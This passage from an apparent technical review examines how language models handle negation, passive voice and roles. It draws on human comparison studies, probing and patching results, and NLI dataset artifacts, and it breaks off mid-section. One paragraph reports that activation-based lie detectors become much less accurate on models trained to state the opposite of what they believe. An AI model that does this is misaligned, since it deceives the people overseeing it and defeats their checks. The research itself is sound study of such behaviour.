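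However, in six experiments by Albu and colleagues, summarised in the same overview, starting a negative sentence with "contrary to expectations" did not by itself make it easier to read. The extra difficulty of reading negation decreased when the preceding text stated the expectation or when the phrase followed a longer story.

Rejecting a possibility also seems to be a separate process from finding a replacement. Dudschig and colleagues report an eye-tracking study by Orenes in which people heard sentences such as "Because he was not hungry, he did not order a salad" while looking at four options on a screen. They looked at "no salad" early and at the alternative, "soup", only late. A person who is asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" has to both reject Madrid and find a replacement.

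### Passives that describe unlikely events

People understand most passive sentences correctly, but they make more mistakes when the sentence describes something implausible. Ferreira (2003) played English speakers active and passive sentences and asked them to name either the doer of the action or the one acted on. They misread implausible passives, such as "The angler was caught by the fish", significantly more often than plausible passives or active sentences, whether plausible or not. Rabovsky, Matsuki and McRae also found more errors on implausible passives and linked them to the N400 brain response in *(Mis)interpretations of implausible passive sentences pattern with N400 amplitudes*.

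The usual explanation is that readers often settle for an interpretation that is good enough. Anglers normally catch fish, so a listener who hears "The angler was caught by the fish" and relies on that expectation and the order of the nouns will think the angler caught the fish. In four later experiments, people read passives faster than actives at the verb and through much of the "by" phrase but made more mistakes on the questions that followed, so slow reading does not seem to be the cause.

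This human error differs from BERT's error on the reversed passives in HANS, because expectations about the world gave no reason to misread those sentences. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 120 people rated how similar pairs of sentences were, and their ratings reflected who did what to whom.

### Forty questions for people and seven models

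In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same short questions. In one, they were told that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer is yes. The 40 questions each named three or five people and used common verbs. The researchers left negation out of the statements because they wanted an easy test and knew that models have trouble with it.

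Seven models answered every question three times at any length and three times when told to use one word. The researchers tested Gemini in February 2024 and the other six, including ChatGPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B, in December 2023. For comparison, 400 native English speakers each answered 20 of the questions three times.

Taken together, the models were no more accurate than guessing. Their individual accuracy ranged from below chance for Bard to 83% for ChatGPT-4, with Llama 2 and Falcon at 66%. People averaged about 90%, and 51 of the 400 made no mistakes.

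The second measure, stability, is the share of questions that got the same answer all three times. It was 66% for Bard, 80% for Gemini and 83% for Falcon. The researchers' statistical model implies about 91% for a typical person on a typical question. If a respondent has the same independent chance p of being right on every try, the expected stability is

p³ + (1 − p)³

For Falcon's accuracy of 66%, this gives a stability of 33%, far below the 83% observed. Falcon therefore tended to get the same questions right or wrong every time, rather than guessing. People's mistakes were also largely consistent, since an accuracy of 90% would give a stability of 73% by the same formula. Part of that consistency may come from people remembering their earlier answers.

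The models were more accurate when told to answer in one word, while people did equally well whether or not they were told to, and always gave one-word answers. Some of the models' longer replies raised irrelevant doubts. For example, when told that "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and asked whether Franck was read to, Gemini answered that it could not be sure without more information, including what John was reading.

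#### A reply with newer models

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, repeated the human test with 120 people. Those who could see the statements and the question together got 85.2% right, while those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared got 73.0%, below the scores of ChatGPT-4 and Falcon. Two newer reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, answered every question correctly in December 2025.

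Rakshit and colleagues consider the 73.0% the better standard, because people normally hear or read a sentence once. For comparisons with a language model, the 85.2% seems fairer, because the model can use every word of the statements while it processes the question, whereas a person without the text is also being tested on memory. By this standard, people still beat all seven of the original models but fall behind the two newer ones. The questions were public by then, so GPT-5 may have been trained on them.

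The repeat study does not fully explain why its participants scored below the original 90%. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that the earlier figure included two trivial attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, but Dentella and colleagues say they excluded these. Even if the checks made up 5% of the trials and everyone passed them, removing them would lower the figure only to about 89.5%.

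The reply's objections to the scoring are more damaging. A new group of people judged the models' 840 free-length answers. Majorities of at least 80% accepted 191 answers that the original study had marked wrong and rejected 54 that it had marked right. Correcting both sets would raise the models' overall accuracy on free-length answers by about 16 points. One of the 191 was marked wrong because of a coding slip, although Falcon had been asked whether Andrew was laughed at and had correctly answered that he was. The judges reached no 80% majority on about 38% of the answers, so a corrected score can't be precise.

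Some of the questions are also harder than they look. One states "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and asks whether Molly was kissed. The answer key gives "no". A reader who answers "yes" has assumed that Donna kissed Molly back, which people often do but the text does not state. Questions about kissing, hugging or greeting make up 40% of the set. People made more mistakes on these in both studies, and so did Bard and Gemini.

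#### Clauses that don't matter

In the same question, Steve's hug has no bearing on whether anyone kissed Molly. Many of the 40 questions contain such surplus clauses, and people answered about one in seven wrongly even with the text in front of them. It is unclear how much of that is due to the surplus clauses, because neither study included versions without them. Jia and Liang's reading test does allow that comparison. Adding a random decoy sentence lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the average system's by about 29.

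### Speed, first impressions and considered answers

People are slower on negative sentences, but this has no direct counterpart in a model that replies with one word, because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word fragment whether or not the text contains "not". A reasoning model can do more computation by writing more.

Readers' initial responses to negation resemble BERT's more closely than their final judgments do. Ettinger took her robin sentences from Fischler's 1983 experiment, and BERT's preference for "bird" after "A robin is not a" matches the smaller N400 brain response that readers showed to that word. Natural wording also helped both human readers and BERT-large with negation. But the N400 measures how easily a reader processes a word, not what the reader believes. Fischler's participants still had to judge whether the sentence was true, and a person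 can overrule the association between "robin" and "bird" at that stage. BERT only ranks possible words, so the same association produces an error.

When people think before answering, the errors they share with models are those in which world knowledge competes with the wording, such as assuming that a kiss was returned. They may also share errors on implausible passives, but confirming this would require testing models on Ferreira's sentences. The early models' reversal of negated multiple-choice questions looks much less human, because crowd workers almost never made that mistake on NeQA. BERT's acceptance of every reversed passive in HANS also looks much less human, because people's mistakes on that test did not favor either answer.

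In Dentella and colleagues' study and its repeat, people scored 12 points higher when they could reread the statements, while the older models did worse when they could write at length, though the coding errors exaggerate that loss. Rakshit and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B assigned a higher probability to the correct answer, "Yes" or "No", than to the wrong one on all 40 questions, even though only 66% of its written answers had been marked correct.

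## Measurements inside the models

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the answer doesn't show whether the model failed to process the "not" or processed it and still gave the wrong answer. To find out, researchers record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and sometimes change them to see the effect.

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers update it in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and neurons, which process each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. In most current models, a token can receive information only from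 earlier tokens, so only the final token's list can reflect the whole text. Most measurements therefore use that list.

### Comparing, reading and changing activations

The simplest method, representational similarity, compares the lists u and v that a model produces for two sentences. The usual measure is the cosine,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If an active sentence is closer to its passive than to a version with the roles reversed, information about roles must be present and must carry weight.

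The reverse result doesn't show that information about who did what is missing. Suppose a list has ten numbers, each 1 or −1. Nine record whether the sentence is active or passive, and one records who the agent is. An active sentence and its passive agree on one number and differ on nine, so their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. The active sentence and its role-reversed version differ only on the agent number, so their cosine is 0.8. Judging by cosine alone, the roles seem not to matter, although one of the ten numbers records them perfectly.

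A probe tests whether information can be read from a model's activations. Researchers record activations for many labelled sentences, train a simple classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is readable at that point in the model. However, the model may not use the information, and the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the label.

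Activation patching tests for use. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second answer changes. They often express the effect as

effect = (patched − unpatched) / (donor − unpatched)

where each term is the log-probability of a chosen answer. An effect of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means that the model now treats that answer as it did in the donor run. Patching shows that activations influence the answer, but not what information they carry. The two inputs therefore have to be alike except in the feature under test. Researchers can also switch a component off or amplify it.

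### Roles in models of up to 8 billion parameters

Denning and colleagues compared the activations of BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B for 94 simple sentences and altered versions of each. The altered versions of "The lawyer saved the author" include the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the same roles, and the active "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. Either person could plausibly save the other.

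In all four, the original sentence was closer to the role-reversed sentence than to the passive. People instead judged the passive closer to the original, rating it about as similar as a close paraphrase, "The attorney rescued the writer". They rated the role-reversed sentence no more similar to the original than one in which the roles, voice and words had all changed.

The order of the nouns can't explain the models' result, since both altered sentences put "the author" first. But word overlap could, because the reversed sentence uses the same five words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The comparison with people is also loose, because the researchers asked people to judge similarity but gave the models no task.

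Role information could still be stored in a few of the numbers, as in the ten-number example. To look for it, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained linear classifiers to tell from the activations of two sentences whether the roles were the same or reversed, and tested the classifiers on constructions left out of the training. If they had tested on the same constructions, a classifier could have succeeded just by checking whether the nouns had changed places and only one sentence contained "by".

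Most classifiers scored below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best one, on a middle layer of GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were left out, so it had probably learned features of particular constructions.

These low scores don't prove that the information is missing. Each classifier received the difference between two sentences' activations. Suppose an activation is 1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is. Two sentences with the same agent then differ by 0, and two with different agents differ by 2 or −2, depending on the order of subtraction. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so a linear classifier can miss this information unless the order of subtraction is consistent.

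Attention heads gave better results. The researchers could examine them only in BERT, the one model of the four in which words also attend to later words. A classifier using the best head recognised matching roles 79% of the time, and its accuracy was nearly the same however much the two constructions differed. In this head, verbs attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions, regardless of where the two appeared in the sentence. For comparison, about 70% of the human participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed ones.

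Role information was therefore readable in BERT, but Denning and colleagues did not switch any heads off to see whether BERT's predictions depend on them. After fine-tuning on natural language inference, BERT accepted every reversed passive in HANS, so having heads that separate agents from patients evidently doesn't guarantee correct answers about roles.

The study tested what models can learn from word prediction alone, so it excluded models trained further on human feedback, such as ChatGPT. Its findings therefore don't cover the assistants that people use.

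### Negation overridden in late layers

For *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and the same prompt without "not". They compared the scores of two endings, for example "frog" and "mammal". The table gives percentages:

| Model | Right without "not" | Right with "not" | "Not" shifted the scores the right way | Right with "not", late attention off |
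|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 94.1 | 50.5 | 97.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 92.4 | 57.6 | 96.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 90.7 | 55.7 | 95.1 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 95.5 | 49.7 | 97.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 94.9 | 45.2 | 95.4 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 95.1 | 54.0 | 98.0 | 68.7 |

The third column of figures shows how a model can react to "not" and still be wrong. If "frog" leads "mammal" by 6 points without "not" and by 1 point with it, the scores have moved in the right direction, but the model still chooses "frog". The measure is lenient because any inserted word that weakened a strong preference for "frog" would also count.

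The last column is better evidence. An inactive attention head usually attends to the first token of the text, so Zhou and colleagues switched heads off by restricting their attention to that token and the current one. When they did this to every head from a certain layer onwards, all six models answered more of the negated prompts correctly. Just randomizing the models' choices would have left accuracy near 50%. The earlier layers must therefore contain information about the negation that the later attention heads override, apparently by raising the probability of words that often occur near "amphibian".

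The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best one for each model. About a third of the answers stayed wrong, so the late heads aren't the only cause of failure. In OLMo 2, whose developers published versions from different points in training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shortcut forms in that early phase.

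They also traced how "not" affects the answer in Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 4, a linear classifier applied to the activations at the word "amphibian" could detect almost perfectly whether "not" had come before it. Attention around layer 14 then carried information to the final token. Switching off this attention sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while switching off attention around layer 17 raised accuracy.

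Zhou and colleagues converted the attention heads' output into scores for words, as the model does after its last layer, to see what the heads contributed. When the prompt excluded gases, the heads raised the score of "solid". When it excluded places near the ocean, they raised the score of "inland". The researchers call this construction, because the model builds a meaning for the whole negated phrase. The alternative, suppression, only lowers the scores of words related to the excluded concept. They found evidence of construction in more than 80% of prompts and of suppression in more than 30%, and conclude that construction plays the larger role.

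These percentages are hard to compare. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers, and one suitable word among the 90 was enough to count as a match. Far more words fit "not a gas" than are closely related to "gas", so the judge had more chances to find signs of construction. Testing the judge on the promoted words from the same prompts without "not" would show how often it finds a match by chance.

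### Suppression and a stock alternative

Yoon and colleagues studied open questions such as the one about Spain. In their October 2026 benchmark, models often responded to these questions by repeating the answer that the question had ruled out. Their main internal analysis used Gemma 3 12B and started with cases in which the model had given a suitable alternative.

Patching showed that "not" has little direct effect on the final token. Its influence first reaches words that describe the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and then reaches the final token in layers 22 to 25. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a third study from 2026, reports a similar route in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, where negation first merges with information about the relation in question.

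Adding "not" to a question changes the activations at the final token in much the same direction whatever the question. In layer 22, the changes for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with the mean change. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this mean change from the activations for negated questions, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The direction therefore has a causal role, but removing it often isn't enough to restore the original answer.

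Later layers turn this signal into an answer through three changes:

- Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons promote a favourite city, such as "Paris".

The models' usual answer to a negated question hardly depends on which answer the question excludes. This explains why they repeated an answer more often when it was also their usual one.

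When the model repeated the excluded answer, the same changes also occurred, but were weaker. When the model avoided the excluded answer, adding "not" cut the share of one head's attention that went to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it repeated the answer, that share started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% with "not" in the question. The model therefore at least partly registered "not", at least in these cases. These measurements don't show whether it treated the word as the user's slip, because discounting "not" would also weaken the changes.

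Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to insufficient suppression, but their interventions suggest that the neurons' weak push towards an alternative matters more than incomplete suppression by the selected heads. Removing what these heads contributed from words like "Spain" changed only 5.1% of the failed answers, while doubling the neurons' response to negation changed 41.4%. Doing both changed 42.4%, so neither explains most of the failures.

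### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both groups report that "not" first affects the words near it, and that attention in the middle layers then passes the result to the final token. Zhou and colleagues report that the words the model then promotes depend on the excluded concept, so that excluding "gas" promotes "solid", but Yoon and colleagues report that the model mostly defaults to a stock answer.

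The difference probably comes from the tasks. Excluding gases leaves solids and liquids, so "not a gas" has a definite meaning. Excluding the capital of Spain leaves every other city, so a stock answer will nearly always be right. A model could easily use both methods. The models also differed. Zhou and colleagues analysed base versions of Llama and Mistral in detail, while Yoon and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions.

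Their explanations of failure also differ, but they are compatible. A model repeats the excluded answer when

support for the original answer > correction due to "not"

Zhou and colleagues reduced the support by switching off late attention, and Yoon and colleagues increased the correction by amplifying neurons. Both interventions fixed some errors but left many. Switching off late attention on questions like the one about Spain would show whether models use the same shortcut to answer them.

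The two mechanisms differ in how closely they follow meaning. To construct "solid" from "not" and "gas", a model has to combine the two words. A model can also give a stock answer without taking into account what the question excludes, a superficial method that usually happens to work.

### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

Qu and Gomes looked inside Llama 3.3 70B as it solved school mathematics problems. In their main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which brings in $18. Qu and Gomes divide the model's work into four stages:

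| Stage | Ends at layer (of 80) | Result in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | A supply, two deductions and a price | Accuracy of probes for names and objects in the story falls from 78% to 53%, about chance |
| Operation planning | 36 | (supply − deduction − deduction) × price | Patching |
| Operand binding | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | Accuracy of probes for the problem's numbers rises from chance to 77% |
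| Computation | 80 | 18 | Accuracy of probes for the answer rises from chance to 93% |

The probe figures come from the position just before the answer, in problems the model solved without writing out its steps. A probe couldn't test for the plan, because many equivalent formulas express the same plan. To test the planning stage, Qu and Gomes used pairs of problems that were alike except that one needed an extra operation. They replaced the activations for the text of the longer problem with those from the shorter problem. Up to layer 22 the effect was 1, meaning the change carried over completely. By layer 36 it had fallen to 0.21, because the model had already taken most of what it needed from the text.

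They used the same method on problems that the model got wrong because of an irrelevant clause, such as the one about five small kiwis. The replacement activations came from versions that had a harmless filler clause and that the model had solved. Replacing activations before layer 22 removed the irrelevant clause's effect on the probability of the correct answer. By layer 36, replacing them had almost no effect. The clause therefore causes the error while the model is choosing its operations, before it fills in the numbers.

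Qu and Gomes then looked for the attention heads responsible. They found the first sentence in the model's written reasoning that used the irrelevant number, and measured how each head's attention to the clause affected the probability that the model would start that sentence. In the planning layers, attention to the clause lowered this probability in 134 heads and raised it in 163.

Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads corrected 51% of the failed answers. Doubling a similar number of heads outside the planning layers, an arbitrary disturbance, corrected 19%, so the gain specific to the chosen heads is about 32 points. Doubling the 163 heads that favoured using the clause corrected 33%, which suggests that they do more than cause mistakes.

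A second test suggests that both groups of heads take part in ordinary planning. Qu and Gomes switched them off on problems that had no irrelevant clause and that the model had previously solved. Accuracy fell to 47% without the 134 heads, 6% without the 163, and 2% with both groups switched off. When they switched off the same total number of heads elsewhere, accuracy was 98%.

Turning off the planning heads also changed the kind of error the model made. In one problem, fog spreads over a city 42 miles across and takes 398 minutes to cover each 3-mile stretch, so covering the whole city takes 5,572 minutes. With the planning heads off, the model answered 398. With random heads off, it chose the right operations but made a small arithmetic error and answered 5,570. Two annotators who didn't know which heads were off classified 91% of the sampled errors as planning failures when the planning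 heads were off, compared with 10% when random heads were off.

Doubling the heads is not yet a proven fix, because the researchers tried it only on failed problems and the result doesn't show how many correct answers it would spoil. The benefit over random heads was also smaller in smaller models, at most 15 points in Gemma 2 9B and less in Qwen 2.5 14B, although the four stages reappeared in both.

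These findings suggest that models do more than match familiar wording when they solve such problems. A program that only looked up similar problems would not need to drop the story, choose the operations and then insert the numbers. Misleading wording can still change the plan, though, and "but five of them were" is apparently enough to add a subtraction.

### Probes for truth

Researchers train some probes to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, using the model's activations on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". If such a probe detects truth, it should also correctly classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

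In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced in 2023 and found that the probes failed on negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences does not need to account for "not". It can classify those sentences correctly by detecting whether Paris and France are associated, and it will then label "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

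Bürger and colleagues explained the failure in 2024 with two directions in the activations. In simplified form, the activations for a statement are

h = m + t g + t p a

Here *m* is an average, *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth shifts the activations along *g* in the same direction for affirmative and negated statements, but along *a* in opposite directions. The product *t p* is 1 whenever the statement without its "not" would be true, so the shift along *a* depends on whether Paris is in France, not on whether the sentence contains "not".

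A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the sum g + a. If the two directions are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is

(g + a)·(h − m) = t (|g|² − |a|²)

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than a, does no better than chance if g and a are equally long, and gives reversed answers if a is longer.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer and showed that all three cases can occur in the same model. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative statements scored close to 0 on negated ones, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The same kind of probe worked well in the middle layers.

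The strengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, a accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. After that, g accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern is a passing stage in the model's processing. This evidence suggests that the early layers mainly represent whether the named things belong together, and that the middle layers begin to account for the "not".

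Good probe results on negated statements about cities don't extend to truth in general. For statements that require counting or arithmetic, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, probes could detect truth only in later layers. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the direction that the probes found.

#### Is the fault in the model or the probe?

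Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures under negation to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B but succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B and all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and tested only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, where g and a are about equally strong, so a deeper layer might have given a better result.

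Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute the failure to the probe. They trained new probes on the altered statements instead of reusing the old ones. Negation did not change the new probes' performance on simple factual statements for Llama 3.1 8B. They infer that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation.

A new probe's success on negated statements shows that the underlying fact is still readable, but not that the model has combined it with the negation. If every statement in the set contains "not", the probe can check whether Paris and France belong together and reverse the answer, which would work just as well on a model that ignored "not" completely. When Haller and colleagues instead asked the model whether each statement was correct, its ability to separate true from false dropped under negation. A better test would mix affirmative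 and negated statements and require one probe to handle both.

By contrast, new probes scored lower when Haller and colleagues changed the word order, using a program that rearranges sentences in the style of the film character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have." Typos and stray punctuation also lowered the scores, and the losses grew as the text became less predictable to the model. Across several kinds of change, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost separability fastest. The researchers conclude that models' knowledge depends on familiar wording.

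However, the probes always read the final token, and reordering changes which word comes just before it. "France", which determines whether the statement is true, comes last in "The city of Paris is in France" but near the start of "In France, the city of Paris is". Some of the loss may therefore reflect where the model stores the information. Probing several positions would help distinguish the two explanations.

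Truth probes also pick up features that accompany truth in their training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets in which these features conflicted with truth. Many of the eight probes strongly tracked how likely a response was or whether it complied with instructions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that activation-based detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but were much less accurate on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

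## Training data and training experiments

A model that mishandles "not" may lack the information it needs, or have it but never have learned to use it. To find out which, researchers count how often negation matters in the training data, and alter the data or the training procedure to see how the model's answers change.

### Negation words as a clue to the label

The best-documented case concerns NLI models from around 2018, which were trained on sentence pairs written by crowd workers. For SNLI and MNLI, each worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A quick way to write a contradiction is to deny something. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

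Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such habits predict the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes how two sentences relate, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Theirs was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test items and 53.9% of MNLI's.

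To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if the word is equally common under that label and elsewhere. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those containing "nobody" are, the ratio of the two proportions is 0.9/0.33, or 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were all strong signs of contradiction.

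DIIN, one of the best NLI models of the time, scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, so DIIN must also have used the premises.

Counterexamples were rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes an MNLI training set of 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 (0.7%) are entailments with one of those four words. This imbalance could explain why mBERT, in Hartmann and colleagues' experiments, did much better when an inserted "not" made contradiction the right answer than when it made entailment right.

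Deleting the examples that give away their label doesn't solve the problem. If a researcher removes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels. Who writes the sentences also matters. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negation words in the part written by lay people, compared with one of the top three in the part written by experts.

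### How often negation mattered

*An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trained detector found negation in 17% to 30% of sentences in English reviews, conversations, books and news, and in 8.7% of sentences in Wikipedia. Among natural language inference (NLI) datasets, the rate was 22.6% in MNLI, 7.2% in the smaller RTE, and 1.2% in SNLI, whose premises are picture captions.

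The researchers then read 100 negated pairs from each dataset and asked whether removing the negation would change the label. The label would stay the same in 76% of the RTE pairs, 48% of the SNLI pairs and 52% of the MNLI pairs, so a model could ignore the negation in those pairs and still label them correctly.

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, extended the count to eight other datasets and compared RoBERTa's scores on negations that affect the answer with its scores on those that don't. These are four of the eight, with F1 scores on which 1 is perfect:

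| Dataset | Task | Sentences with negation | Negations that don't matter | F1 where negation doesn't matter | F1 where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | Film-review sentiment | 16.0% | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| QQP | Spotting duplicate questions | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| QNLI | Does this passage answer the question? | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

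The two largest drops are based on very few items. The percentages imply about 26 important negations in the QQP sample and 20 in QNLI, compared with roughly 100 each in CommonsenseQA and SST-2. Still, these figures show how a model could score well on popular benchmarks while handling negation badly.

To test whether more examples would help, the 2020 study added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and people relabelled the results. This produced 1,500 new pairs from each NLI dataset. The researchers put 70% of them into the training data and kept the rest for testing. RoBERTa's accuracy was:

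| Dataset | Original items | New negated pairs | New negated pairs after retraining | Most common label among all new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8% | 64.4% | 88.2% | 78.9% |
| SNLI | 91.6% | 52.0% | 75.3% | 56.5% |
| MNLI | 87.9% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 39.3% |

The rarity of negation can't be the only cause, because MNLI contains about as much negation as ordinary English and a model trained on it still lost 24 points. SNLI is larger than MNLI and its score rose by 23 points, so the thousand or so new examples weren't simply too few compared with MNLI's hundreds of thousands. MNLI's texts are longer and come from ten genres, and a thousand examples may cover too little of that variety. Much of the gain on RTE could come from a new surface rule that an added "not" rules out entailment, since always answering "no entailment" would score about 79%.

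### Swapped and passive training examples

BERT's failure on HANS, where it labelled every reversed passive as entailed, raised the same question about word order. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) set out two possible explanations in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. The first is that BERT already represents the grammar but MNLI never required the model to use it. In that case, a few examples of one construction should fix the failure, and the improvement should extend to other constructions. The second is that BERT lacks this information, in which case it will need many examples of each construction.

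They took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became a premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became a hypothesis that does not follow. They added up to 1,215 such pairs to a training set of about 297,000. On HANS items where all the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow, average accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The change varied by construction, as these examples on the HANS patterns show:

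| Premise and hypothesis | Correct answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor thanked the actor. / The actor thanked the doctor. | not entailment | 19% | 100% |
| The doctor thanked the actor who the judge saw. / The actor thanked the judge. | not entailment | 33% | 83% |
| The doctor was thanked by the actor. / The doctor thanked the actor. | not entailment | 1% | 13% |
| The doctor was thanked by the actor. / The actor thanked the doctor. | entailment | 100% | 67% |

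The gain on relative clauses supports the first explanation, because no added example was built to teach them. On passives, however, BERT's average accuracy fell from about 50% to 40% after retraining, because it accepted 87% of the role-reversed passives but only 67% of the correct ones. Answering "no" whenever two names change places would push the results in this direction, since a correct passive reverses the order of the names and a role-reversed one keeps it. That rule can't explain the gain on relative clauses, where the names keep their order and the right answer is still "no". BERT seems to have used grammatical information for some constructions and word order for passives.

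Training directly on 1,215 passive examples didn't help and left accuracy on reversed passives at 1%. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT learned too little about the passive in pretraining for a small amount of further training to work.

### Curing one error and causing the other

The damage to correct passives is an example of a wider trade-off between the two kinds of error. Chen and colleagues measured it in 2022 with a method called SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training and keeps the label. An automatic attack then looked for a substitution that would fool the model. A synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer (oversensitivity), and an antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps it (undersensitivity). These are the success rates on MNLI, where lower is better:

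| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 26.7% | 35.5% | 27.3% | 38.7% |

SAFER runs into the problem that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska described, since sentences with opposite meanings can be close neighbours. The balanced method treats synonyms and antonyms differently. If d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two sentences, x the original, s its synonym version and a its antonym version, the method adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

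α d(x, s) + β max(0, m − d(x, a))

The first term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least a margin m from the original. α and β weight the two terms. This training beats normal training on both attacks, but it loses most of SAFER's protection against synonyms.

Chen and colleagues took their antonyms from a dictionary and didn't have people relabel each altered item, so some substitutions may have left the correct answer unchanged. The balanced model also trained on the same type of substitution the attack used, so its better score doesn't show that it would handle an inserted "not".

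### Penalising the excluded word

Ordinary language-model training contains no direct instruction that "fly" is a bad ending for "Birds cannot ___". Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, added one, using a penalty called unlikelihood loss:

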